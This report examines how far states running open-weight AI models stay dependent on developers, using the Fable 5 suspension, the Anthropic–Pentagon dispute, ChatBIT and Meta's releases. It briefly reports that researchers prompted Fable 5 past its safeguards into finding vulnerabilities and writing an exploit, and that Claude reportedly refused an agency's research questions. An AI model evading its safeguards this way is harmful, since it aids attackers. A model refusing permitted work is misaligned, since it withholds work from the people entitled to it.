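# How far states that hold open-weight AI models still depend on the developers

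## What a state holds when it holds a model's weights

An open-weight model is an artificial-intelligence model whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Governments like such models because they can run them on their own machines, where the developer cannot see how they are used, and because nobody can take the file back. But the model becomes outdated, the software around it needs repair, and a state gets the next version only if somebody decides to release it. A company that objects to what a state does with its model may therefore keep some power over that state, and so may the government that regulates the company. How much power they keep depends first on what the file contains.

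### What is in the file

A language model is a long, fixed calculation. The software cuts a text into short pieces, called tokens, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes those lists through dozens of layers, each of which multiplies them by large tables of weights. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation to get the next. Training sets the weights. The developer's computers run the same calculation over a very large body of text, compare each prediction with the token that came next, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The weights stop changing when training ends.

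The weights are an ordinary file, though a large one. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. Engineers can round the weights to half a byte each, with some loss of quality, which shrinks the file to 50 gigabytes, and it then fits on a portable drive. Running the model is harder than storing it, because the weights have to sit in the fast memory of specialised chips, and a ministry with thousands of users needs many of those chips. It also needs an inference engine, the software that loads the weights and produces the answers. Common ones include vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, all free to download.

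How much of this the user gets depends on how the developer releases the model. Companies often call a model "open source" when they have published only its weights, so the label alone is a poor guide to what the user gets.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Fully open-source model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user gets | Answers, over a network | The weights | The weights, the training data and the training code |
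| Who runs it | The provider | The user, or a cloud company the user picks | The user, or a cloud company the user picks |
| Who can end access | The provider, or a government with authority over it | Nobody, for a copy already on the user's machines | Nobody, for a copy already on the user's machines |
| Can the user train it again from scratch? | No | No | Yes, with enough chips |

### What the holder can and cannot do alone

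Self-hosting means running a model on machines the user controls. A state that does this can use the model as heavily as it likes, on a network with no outside connection, and the developer sees none of the questions. It can copy the weights to any site with the hardware. It can keep the same model for ten years, which matters to an agency that spent months testing it.

A state can also change the model, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised set of examples such as a ministry's own past correspondence. To reduce the computing needed, engineers can leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of added ones, called an adapter. For example, a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million numbers, and correcting it in full would mean training as many again. An adapter instead uses the product of two thin tables, say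 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together have about 131,000 numbers, under 1 per cent as many. A modest set of chips can handle that. An adapter works only with the model it was trained on, so a state that changes its base model has to redo the work. Continued pretraining, which trains the released model on large amounts of new text, allows bigger changes but needs much more computing.

Many releases come with a licence, and some licences include an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. A developer can sue over a breach but has no technical means of stopping one, and a lawsuit is a weak remedy against a foreign state.

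A state that holds only a model's weights lacks the training data, so it cannot check what the model learned from or train a corrected version on the same material. It also lacks the training pipeline, which includes the code, the settings, the failed experiments and the people who know why the settings were chosen. It gets later generations of the model, the stronger releases that eventually replace it, only if the developer publishes them too. The model's information ends at its knowledge cutoff, the latest date its training data cover. The state can partly make up for this by supplying recent documents with each question or by continued pretraining. It can also try distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one, if it has access to one.

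Nobody owes the holder repairs either. The model may have faults of its own, such as a prompt that gets past its safety training. The inference engine may have ordinary security holes, and when its maintainers fix them, the holder has to find, test and install the new version. A hosted provider handles both kinds of repair for its customers without being asked.

A state that has downloaded a model's weights keeps that generation of the model, even if suppliers later refuse to provide anything more. It still depends on others for later generations, fixes and software, and they can choose not to supply them.

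### The June 2026 suspension

The user of a hosted model never holds its weights, even once. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with heavy safeguards. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June the company received an export control directive from the US government. A US official confirmed that it came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable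 way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models remained available.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later gave its account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit. The company thought the recall unjustified but complied. It also trained a new classifier, a small automated system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again.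 It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests.

A foreign ministry that had just moved a service to Fable 5 would have lost the model for nearly three weeks over a matter it had no part in, even though its supplier wanted to keep serving it. When the model came back, it refused more requests because of the new classifier, which runs on Anthropic's servers and which customers cannot opt out of. A ministry running downloaded weights would have had no outage and no new classifier, and would have had to build its own classifier if it wanted one.

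The damage was probably small. Fable 5 was three days old when the order came, and Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models still worked. A user lost whatever advantage Fable 5 had over the next best model it could get, and had the trouble of switching.

### The Pentagon dispute

Earlier in 2026, before a government overrode a willing supplier in June, Anthropic had refused terms set by the US government. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department told the company to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare,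 meaning the use of weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered to keep the models available for as long as a handover to another supplier took.

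On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either designate the company a "supply chain risk", which shuts a firm out of defence contracts, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for departments like the Pentagon, and Hegseth announced the designation. Anthropic said the same day, in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), that it would go to court.

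The lawsuits showed how little Anthropic could have done to enforce its two limits. The Pentagon had justified the designation partly by the danger that the company might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) shows that Anthropic's evidence to the contrary went unrebutted. Once Anthropic has handed the model to the department or a main contractor, it cannot access, alter or shut down that copy, or see what users type into it. The usage limits existed only in the contract. Engineers also cannot patch an installed copy as they would ordinary software. To improve it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before they approve it. Claude is not an open-weight model, but with the copies it had already installed,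 the Pentagon was in much the same position as a state that had downloaded one.

On 27 August the California court held that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on a parallel designation under a different statute. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Part of the evidence was that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). If installed copies do not change, this fear must be about models that Anthropic had yet to deliver. If so, the appeals court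 treated ongoing dependence on a developer as a reasonable ground for dropping it as a supplier. In the continuing litigation, Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

Meanwhile the Pentagon changed suppliers. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors to choose from. On 31 August, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the department's general AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The classified work took longer. As of 11 September, it was due to move off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, a spokesperson confirmed in MeriTalk's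 *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. MeriTalk put the halt at eight months after the designation, two months later than Hegseth had allowed.

Part of the delay seems to come from Maven, the Palantir-run platform the Pentagon uses to sort intelligence. Claude was part of it, and staff were still using Claude the week before the announcement, according to BBC reporting relayed in TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told the BBC that the depth of that integration made quick removal difficult. But the department gave no reason for missing its deadline, and a war with Iran and the court cases were going on at the same time, so the time it took is at best a rough guide to the technical difficulty. The Pentagon is also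 a very rich buyer with three large competitors under contract. It chose to leave Anthropic, which had withheld nothing, so the episode is evidence of how hard it is to change suppliers but little evidence of the effects of a developer's refusal.

### How much a refusal can cost

Developer leverage is the cost a developer can impose on a user by withholding something. For a state that holds weights, the thing withheld would be the next generation, or fixes, or support. A state that meets such a refusal has three responses. It can stay with the model it has, switch to another supplier's, or build its own. Each has a cost, in money, delay and worse answers, which one should count from where the state would have been had the developer gone on supplying it. The state will pick the cheapest, so the developer's leverage is at most the smallest of the three:

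leverage ≤ min(cost of staying, cost of switching, cost of building)

This is a ceiling, because the state may find a cheaper mixture, such as staying for a year and then switching. The developer would also lose customers and damage its reputation by refusing, so it may not carry out the threat. If every supplier refuses, because one government controls them all or because several governments act together, the state cannot switch and the ceiling rises to the smaller of the other two.

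Here is an example with invented numbers, for a tax office that runs an open-weight model. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| | Over one year | Over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of staying | 5 | 90 |
| Cost of switching | 20 | 20 |
| Cost of building | 400 | 600 |
| Most that one developer's refusal can cost | 5 | 20 |
| Most that a refusal by every supplier can cost | 5 | 90 |

Suppose the developer objects to some use of the model that is worth 50 million to the state over three years. Acting alone, the developer can impose a cost of 20 million, so the state will bear the cost and continue the use. A refusal by every supplier would cost the state 90 million if it held for all three years, so the state would do better to give up the use. But even that refusal would cost only 5 million in the first year, because the old model would still be nearly as good as the new ones.

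If the tax office had used a hosted model, it could not have kept using that model after the provider ended access, so the first row would not apply. A refusal by one provider would then cost up to 20 million in the first year, and a refusal by all providers up to 400 million. In this example, having the weights is worth a great deal in the first year of a refusal by all providers and much less after that. How fast that value falls depends on how quickly newer models improve and whether a tax office needs the improvement.

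Real figures for these rows are hard to find, and the available evidence comes from several countries. ChatBIT, which Chinese military researchers built on an old Llama model from Meta, and the security flaws of inference engines illustrate the drawbacks of keeping an existing model. Singapore's move from Llama and Google's Gemma to the Chinese model Qwen is an example of switching, and South Korea's attempt to train its own models is an example of building. The supply of new generations depends on decisions such as Meta's retreat from open releases and partial return, OpenAI's publication of its gpt-oss models, and China's draft export controls on weights.

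## ChatBIT, a military model built on an old Llama

In 2024 six Chinese researchers, two of them at institutes of the Chinese military, published a paper on ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence work. They built it on Llama, the family of open-weight models that the American company Meta began releasing in 2023. Meta's terms forbid military use. Meta objected when reporters asked about the paper, but this had no visible effect. The case is good evidence that a developer cannot take a model back. It is much weaker evidence of how much a state loses by continuing to use an old one. That question requires experiments on how models age.

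### What the researchers built

The two military authors worked at the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The other four came from the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University. Their paper is about open-source intelligence, which means intelligence drawn from public material such as news sites and social media. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, complained that existing models made up too much to be usable for this. They collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion weights on them. They probably trained an adapter, since Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, cites their paper when describing that method.

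Accounts differ on which version of Llama ChatBIT was built on. The paper's abstract has only "LLaMA-13B". Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*, the Reuters report that made the case known, called it Llama 2 and dated its release to February 2023. Meta released the first Llama that month and Llama 2 in July, so the first Llama is the more likely base. It was more than a year old when the paper appeared.

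The researchers tested ChatBIT on military questions against Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that another team had also made from Llama. They scored both with BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. On scales that normally run to 100, ChatBIT led by 2.4 points on BLEU and by 1.6 to 3.2 points on three versions of ROUGE. These are small leads over a weak model. The scores also depend more on similar wording than on truth, so an answer can score well and still get a crucial date wrong. Cheung describes a more informative example, in which ChatBIT described the US Army Research Laboratory accurately and Vicuna got it wrong, though the researchers chose that example.

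Reuters made the result sound more impressive by reporting that ChatBIT beat models "roughly 90% as capable" as OpenAI's GPT-4, but Cheung's analysis shows that this figure is a 2023 claim about Vicuna. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, played the result down, telling Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens that go into most models. That comparison is a little unfair, because a fine-tuned model keeps what its base model learned, in this case from about a trillion tokens. A hundred thousand examples can teach a model military vocabulary and a style of answering, but probably not much about the world that Llama had not already learned.

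### Why Meta's ban had no force

Meta's acceptable use policy prohibits "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Molly Montgomery, the company's director of public policy, told Reuters, "Any use of our models by the People's Liberation Army is unauthorized". Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta’s Llama* (2024), a fuller printing of the same Reuters story, quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that the alleged role of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI.

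Meta's only recourse would have been to sue, and it learned of the use only because the researchers published it. Cheung called such licence terms "paper tigers", and RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, also noted that they were hard to enforce once a developer had released a model.

The researchers do not seem to have taken much notice of Meta's statement. Six weeks later, one of the two military institutes applied for a patent on a system that writes Chinese news briefs from English-language websites. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, reports that the application listed Llama among the models such a system could use, and that the applicants included Geng Guotong, a ChatBIT author. A patent application can name a model that nobody has run, so this is better evidence of intent than of use.

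Withholding later models would not have helped Meta much either, because the PLA could turn to Chinese suppliers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V3 and R1 models in December 2024 and January 2025. By late May, Haver's team had counted over 150 references to DeepSeek in the procurement records of the PLA and the Chinese defence industry, some of them repeats from the same document. References to other Chinese models were much rarer. A developer has little leverage over a user who can easily switch models, so Meta had almost none over the PLA.

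It is not known whether the military used ChatBIT. The paper left the question open, China's defence ministry did not reply to Reuters, and Reuters could not confirm the model's capabilities. If ChatBIT never left the laboratory, no users were affected as the model became outdated.

### How a frozen model falls behind

In an August 2024 article summarised by Haver, the PLA's own newspaper, PLA Daily, argued that large models could serve as encyclopedias but could not replace up-to-date intelligence, because they can only draw on their training data.

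*Are LLMs Prescient* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) was an early attempt to measure the effect. In its test, Daily Oracle, a program picks six news articles each day, and a language model turns them into true-or-false and multiple-choice questions worded as predictions, such as which streaming service will carry a certain film by May 2024. A further check removes questions that are vague or that a reader could have answered before the article came out.

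The published results cover 31,510 questions from January 2020 to December 2024 and eight models. When the models had no documents to consult, their average accuracy on true-or-false questions fell from 64.7 per cent at the start of the period to 50.7 per cent at the end, about what guessing would give. On multiple-choice questions it fell from 58.3 to 51.7 per cent. Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model with a knowledge cutoff of March 2023, scored 65.1 per cent on the true-or-false questions from 2020 and 57.0 per cent on those from 2024.

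These figures don't give a yearly rate of decay because they mix several effects. Answers about events before a model's cutoff may have been in its training data, while the model has to forecast later events. Accuracy also declined before the cutoff, perhaps because training data covers the newest events thinly. Two of the models often refused to answer, which the scoring counts as an error.

Later work gives another reason for caution, because tests that show models declining after their training cutoff partly measure the form of the question. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight frontier models over 26 months, with questions that a language model had written from scientific papers, and found no decline after the cutoff. It also had a language model reword questions from tests on which models had declined, without changing the solutions, and the decline disappeared. Rewording still cannot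 supply facts from after a model's training ended, such as who won a later election.

A state may not know when its model's knowledge stops. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested models on dated events and found that developers' stated cutoffs can differ from the real ones by months or even years. Smaller models, which a ministry can run most easily, were also less likely to decline questions about events after their cutoff, and so more likely to invent an answer.

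### Giving the old model new documents

The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of current documents and gives the model the best matches along with the question. Dai and colleagues tried this with five news articles per question. Accuracy rose, especially when the articles were recent, but the downward trend remained. When they supplied the article that contained the answer, accuracy reached around 90 per cent, but most models still did worse on later events. They attribute this to the models' outdated internal picture of the world and its language, which made them worse at reading new text.

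Retrieval works better where somebody controls the documents. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, wrote 312 questions on German law whose answers depend on which version of a statute applies. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The objection is valid, but before 1 January 2025 the law required a signed letter. Without documents, models did very badly on amendments made after their cutoff. Answers improved substantially on every type of question when the software identified the date of the events and searched only the law in force on that date. Ordinary web search helped inconsistently and tended to steer models towards the newest law even when an older version applied. The models tested on recent amendments were hosted, but a state could build the same date filter around its own model.

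How much documents help also depends on the model. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested models on hard questions about changing facts, with and without web search, in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*. All but the last two models in the table are open-weight.

| Model | Correct without search (%) | Correct with search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B (Google) | 15.3 | 17.4 |
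| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 16.0 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | 13.9 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 16.7 | 40.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google, hosted) | 34.0 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI, hosted) | 48.6 | 70.1 |

The percentages are consistent with a set of only 144 questions, so gaps of a few points mean little. For a state considering keeping its current model, the most useful comparison is between the two Qwen models of similar size. Without search, they score about the same. With search, the newer Qwen3.8-27B gains nearly 24 points and the older Qwen3-32B gains 13, and the newer model also beats an older one almost nine times its size. A state that keeps an older model can supply new facts through documents, but it still lacks the newer model's greater skill at using them.

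Hu and colleagues studied why searches fail, using the two strongest hosted models. They reran each failed question with only the correct documents, and then with those documents plus everything else the search had returned. The most common problem was that a model had the right evidence but relied on a conflicting page. A better search engine may not fix this, since Qwen3.8-27B did about equally well with two different search tools.

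### Putting new knowledge into the weights

A state can also update the model it holds through continued pretraining. The state collects text written after the knowledge cutoff, filters out the poor material, and trains the model on the rest with small adjustments, to avoid overwriting too much of what the model has learned. It then repeats the instruction training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and tests the result on old skills as well as new facts. This is far cheaper than training a model from scratch, as South Korea has been trying to do.

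*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) did this with six open-weight models of one to eight billion weights, three of them Llamas. One server with eight Nvidia H200 chips was enough. The main data set was 6 billion tokens of educational web pages, nearly all from 2024 and 2025. A looser selection of 40 billion tokens gave almost no further benefit, and most of the benefit came in the first third of the training. Large enough adapters worked as well as changing all the weights and needed less memory.

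On Daily Oracle questions about events after the cutoff, five of the six models improved. The average gain was 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest was 0.09. A Llama with 3 billion weights went from 0.484 to 0.540, so it still got many answers wrong. The Llamas gained less than the other models, possibly because Meta had trained them on so much text for their size that they had little room left to learn. Öncel and colleagues note that the evidence for this explanation is only a correlation.

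The updated models also lost some of what they knew. Llama-3.1-8B corrected its answers to 16.0 per cent of the true-or-false questions on later events, but got wrong another 14.2 per cent that it had answered correctly before. Some of these changes must come from guessing, since random answers would be right half the time. Over 191 comparisons across models and settings, each additional correct answer came with about 0.6 newly wrong ones. General skills held up much better. The average over thirteen standard tests stayed within 0.01 of the original for every model, and the worst loss on any single test was 0.06, though a model that only keeps its old level still falls behind its successors.

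Updating a model can also make it worse. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment that trained new facts directly into a Llama model already tuned as an assistant. The model's general performance fell, most of all with the largest set, 1,536 facts. Mixing in ordinary instruction examples recovered only part of the loss at that size.

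Repeated updates can make a model gradually forget older material. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) started models on web text from May 2013 and updated them month by month to July 2024. Models updated only with new text forgot much of the older material within a few years. When half of each month's training text came from earlier months, the updated models roughly matched a series retrained from scratch every two years, with 2.6 times less computing. Öncel's models were updated only once, and their new data repeated much of the old because most pages in a fresh web crawl come from addresses crawled before. A state that wants to maintain a model for ten years should therefore also keep an archive of old text. It will not have the developer's own data, but public web crawls go back far enough to use instead.

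The largest model in these training experiments had 8 billion weights. A ministry running a model with 100 billion would need much more hardware, and the experiments did not test whether the same method works at that size.

### Which work suffers

For some tasks, such as routing letters to the right department or transcribing recorded speech, the input contains nearly everything the model needs. An old model can be expected to keep doing these two tasks well for years, though this is an inference, because none of these experiments tested them. Li and colleagues offer some indirect support, finding that older text remained useful for answering mathematics questions and for documenting NumPy, a long-established programming library, but hurt results on the fast-changing PyTorch library. Dai and colleagues saw performance decline even when a model was given the right article, which suggests that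 some loss does occur, for instance as new agencies and terms appear. An office could deal with that by occasionally training a fresh adapter on recent letters, but it would still miss any improvements a newer model might offer.

Work that depends on changing facts costs more to sustain. A benefits office has to keep every dated version of its rules and have staff check that the software retrieves the right one, but it already bears most of this ongoing expense for its human staff. Open-source intelligence, the job ChatBIT was meant for, is harder because nobody controls the documents. It relies on the kind of conflicting and partly unreliable web pages that misled even the strongest models in Hu's tests.

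Haver judged that the PLA was probably worried about foreign agencies using generative AI to plant convincing fakes in the public material its analysts read. As the fakes get better, a frozen model will catch fewer of them.

Cyber defence is the clearest case of this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state's software has 100 hidden flaws and its model can find 60 of them. While attackers' tools find the same 60, the state can repair every flaw they know of. If the attackers then move to a newer model that finds those and 20 more, they have 20 ways in, even though the state's model has not got worse. Giving the model new documents helps only with flaws that somebody has already published, and the evidence so far suggests that continued pretraining leaves a model's general ability about the same. A tax office can choose to keep an ageing model for another year, but how long a network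 defender can keep one depends on the attackers' tools.

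## Meta's Llama and Muse releases, 2023 to 2026

A state can put up with an ageing model more easily if a better one arrives every few months. Meta released Llama models at that pace until Llama 4 in April 2025, but its next open-weight model came 16 months later, under another name. Meta treated all users alike and was not punishing anyone, but during the gap Llama users were in much the same position as a state whose supplier had refused it the next generation, so the gap gives a rough idea of the effects of such a refusal.

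| Release | Date | Weights | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | February 2023 | Approved researchers only, then leaked | Research use only |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Open | No military use; the largest companies need Meta's permission |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Open | As for Llama 2, plus a clause shutting out people and companies in the EU |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed | Only Meta can run it |
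| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Open | Standard Apache 2.0 licence, with no list of forbidden uses |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Open | No military use; firms that sell access need Meta's permission above a revenue threshold |
| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | Closed | Only Meta can run it |

### The open releases

Meta gave the first Llama only to researchers who applied for it. About a week later somebody put the weights on a file-sharing network, where anyone could get them. Llama 2 was free to download and open to business use. Fortune (2023) reported that its licence required organisations with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, and barred everyone from using Llama 2 to improve other language models. The user threshold affected a handful of Meta's biggest rivals and no government.

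Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made his fullest case for openness in a public letter published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He wrote that many organisations did not want to depend on models they could not run themselves, because a closed provider could change the model, alter the terms or stop serving them. He also wrote that Meta could afford to give Llama away because its business was not selling access to models. He thought China would soon get hold of closed models anyway, since spies could steal weights that fit on a portable drive. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models* quotes a passage in which he expected Llama to be the most advanced model family in the industry from 2025.

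Llama 4 did not achieve that. Meta had also published flattering benchmark scores for it, but later admitted that some came from specialised versions it had not released, while the version people could download did worse (Fortune, 2026). A ministry choosing an open-weight model is safer if it runs its own tests on the file it will use.

### Governments adopt Llama

In early November 2024, days after Reuters reported on ChatBIT, Meta opened Llama to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. It soon added Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States. In September 2025 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the US government, approved Llama for federal agencies. The same week Meta extended the offer to France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea,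 and to EU institutions and NATO.

One contractor, the translation company Lilt, used Llama to help the US military analyse foreign intelligence. Lilt's software has to run on government servers with no internet connection, so the company couldn't use OpenAI's hosted models and instead used Llama, Google's Gemma or its own models, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military*.

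Meta granted all this by exception and did not change its general rule. Its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), written five months after the first exception, still forbids military use and espionage. Meta was in effect choosing which armed forces had its permission, though others, such as India's or Brazil's, could download the same file on the same day.

The allies gained the right to use Llama models just as Meta stopped releasing new ones. Llama 4 was already five months old when Meta invited France and Japan in, and Meta has released no newer Llama since. Zuckerberg had also already signalled a change of policy.

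### Sixteen months without a new model

In a second letter, published on 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". On a call with investors that day, he gave two more reasons for caution. Some models were becoming too big for most outsiders to run, and sharing them might mainly help competitors.

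In December Bloomberg Law's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported that Meta was turning to a model it would charge for and might keep closed. That model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026 and ran only on Meta's servers, mostly inside Meta's own products. Careful Llama users therefore had eight months' warning from the letter and four from the article.

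On the day Muse Spark launched, Zuckerberg wrote that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), but he gave no date. Users could not tell whether to wait for these models or switch to another developer's. Waiting had also become riskier. Before 2025, the longest gap between Llama generations was nine months, from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

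Llama users had fallen far behind Muse Spark, Meta's closed model. Muse Spark scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests of economically useful tasks, while Llama 4 Maverick, the larger of the two Llama 4 models, scored 18, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. But Llama users could have moved to another developer's open-weight model. Chinese developers released strong ones throughout the pause, and OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025. For users who switched, the pause meant only the work of switching, which includes testing the new model and redoing any fine-tuning.

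Many developers seem to have switched from Llama, or at least stopped paying attention to Meta. *Life After Llama*, an April commentary from DeepLearning.AI, described concern among developers who had built on Llama and called the change a significant loss for them. By June, Rob May, who runs the AI startup Neurometric, was saying that the AI community "largely ignores Meta at this point", as quoted in ABP Live's *Meta's New AI Is Inside Facebook, Instagram & WhatsApp*. One executive's opinion is weak evidence of how many people left, but if he is right, Meta had much less to withhold by June than a year earlier.

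The same commentary reports Meta's claim that Muse Spark matched Llama 4 Maverick's abilities with less than a tenth of the training compute. If that holds for other developers, a state building its own equivalent of a 2025 model in 2026 would need far less hardware than Meta did. It would still need people who know how to achieve those savings, and Meta had just spent heavily on hiring such people.

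### The return, one step behind

On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer and promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market (Nolan 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'*). Meta distilled Glimmer, which has about 30 billion weights, from Muse Spark. After compression it fits on a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. Meta's model card, copied in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, gives a knowledge cutoff of 4 January 2026. Llama 4's cutoff was August 2024, so a user who switched from it to Glimmer gained about 17 months of knowledge.

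The card also describes Glimmer as generally less capable than Muse Spark and compares it with two open-weight models of similar size. Across twelve tests of coding and agent work, in which the model uses tools over many steps, Glimmer beat Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B on seven and lost on five. Llama users who had waited through the pause therefore got a model about as good as one they could already have used, and those who had switched to Qwen had little reason to return.

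Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October, 18 months after Llama 4. It has 816 billion weights but uses only 42 billion of them for each token, so it runs much faster than its size suggests. At two bytes per weight, the file is still about 1.6 terabytes. Meta demonstrated the model on two Apple desktop computers with about one terabyte of memory between them, so the company must have rounded the weights to little more than a byte each, or less. Two desktops can serve a small team but not a ministry with thousands of users.

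*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) claims a lead only among American models, which is sensible given the scores. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that the model scored 76.4 on a coding test, behind three Chinese open-weight models, the best of which scored 85. It came first, with 89.2, on a test of choosing and using software tools. These scores all come from Meta's own table, and Meta's record with Llama 4 is a reason to check them.

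Muse Spark Open was also already behind what Meta was selling. Meta based it on Muse Spark 1.2, which dated from August, and by then listed version 1.3 on its developer site. On 12 October, three days before the open release, Meta had announced two stronger closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, which it said rivalled the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude, according to ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* notes that Meta published no performance figures for Wonder, so outsiders cannot tell how large the gap is.

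Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, has said that the company generally does not open its most advanced technology. If that remains the policy, a state relying on Meta's open models will always hold one somewhat older than the model Meta sells. The age difference would matter little to a tax office but may be a problem for a network defender.

### Why Meta stopped and started again

In June 2026 Wang gave safety as a reason for keeping Muse Spark closed. Early in training the model had set off internal alarms, particularly over help with biological weapons, and Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta's Muse Spark as an 'Appetizer'* (2026) quotes him as saying that such risks are much harder to reduce once a model is open. He is right, because people who download a model don't have to run a classifier like the one Anthropic put in front of Fable 5.

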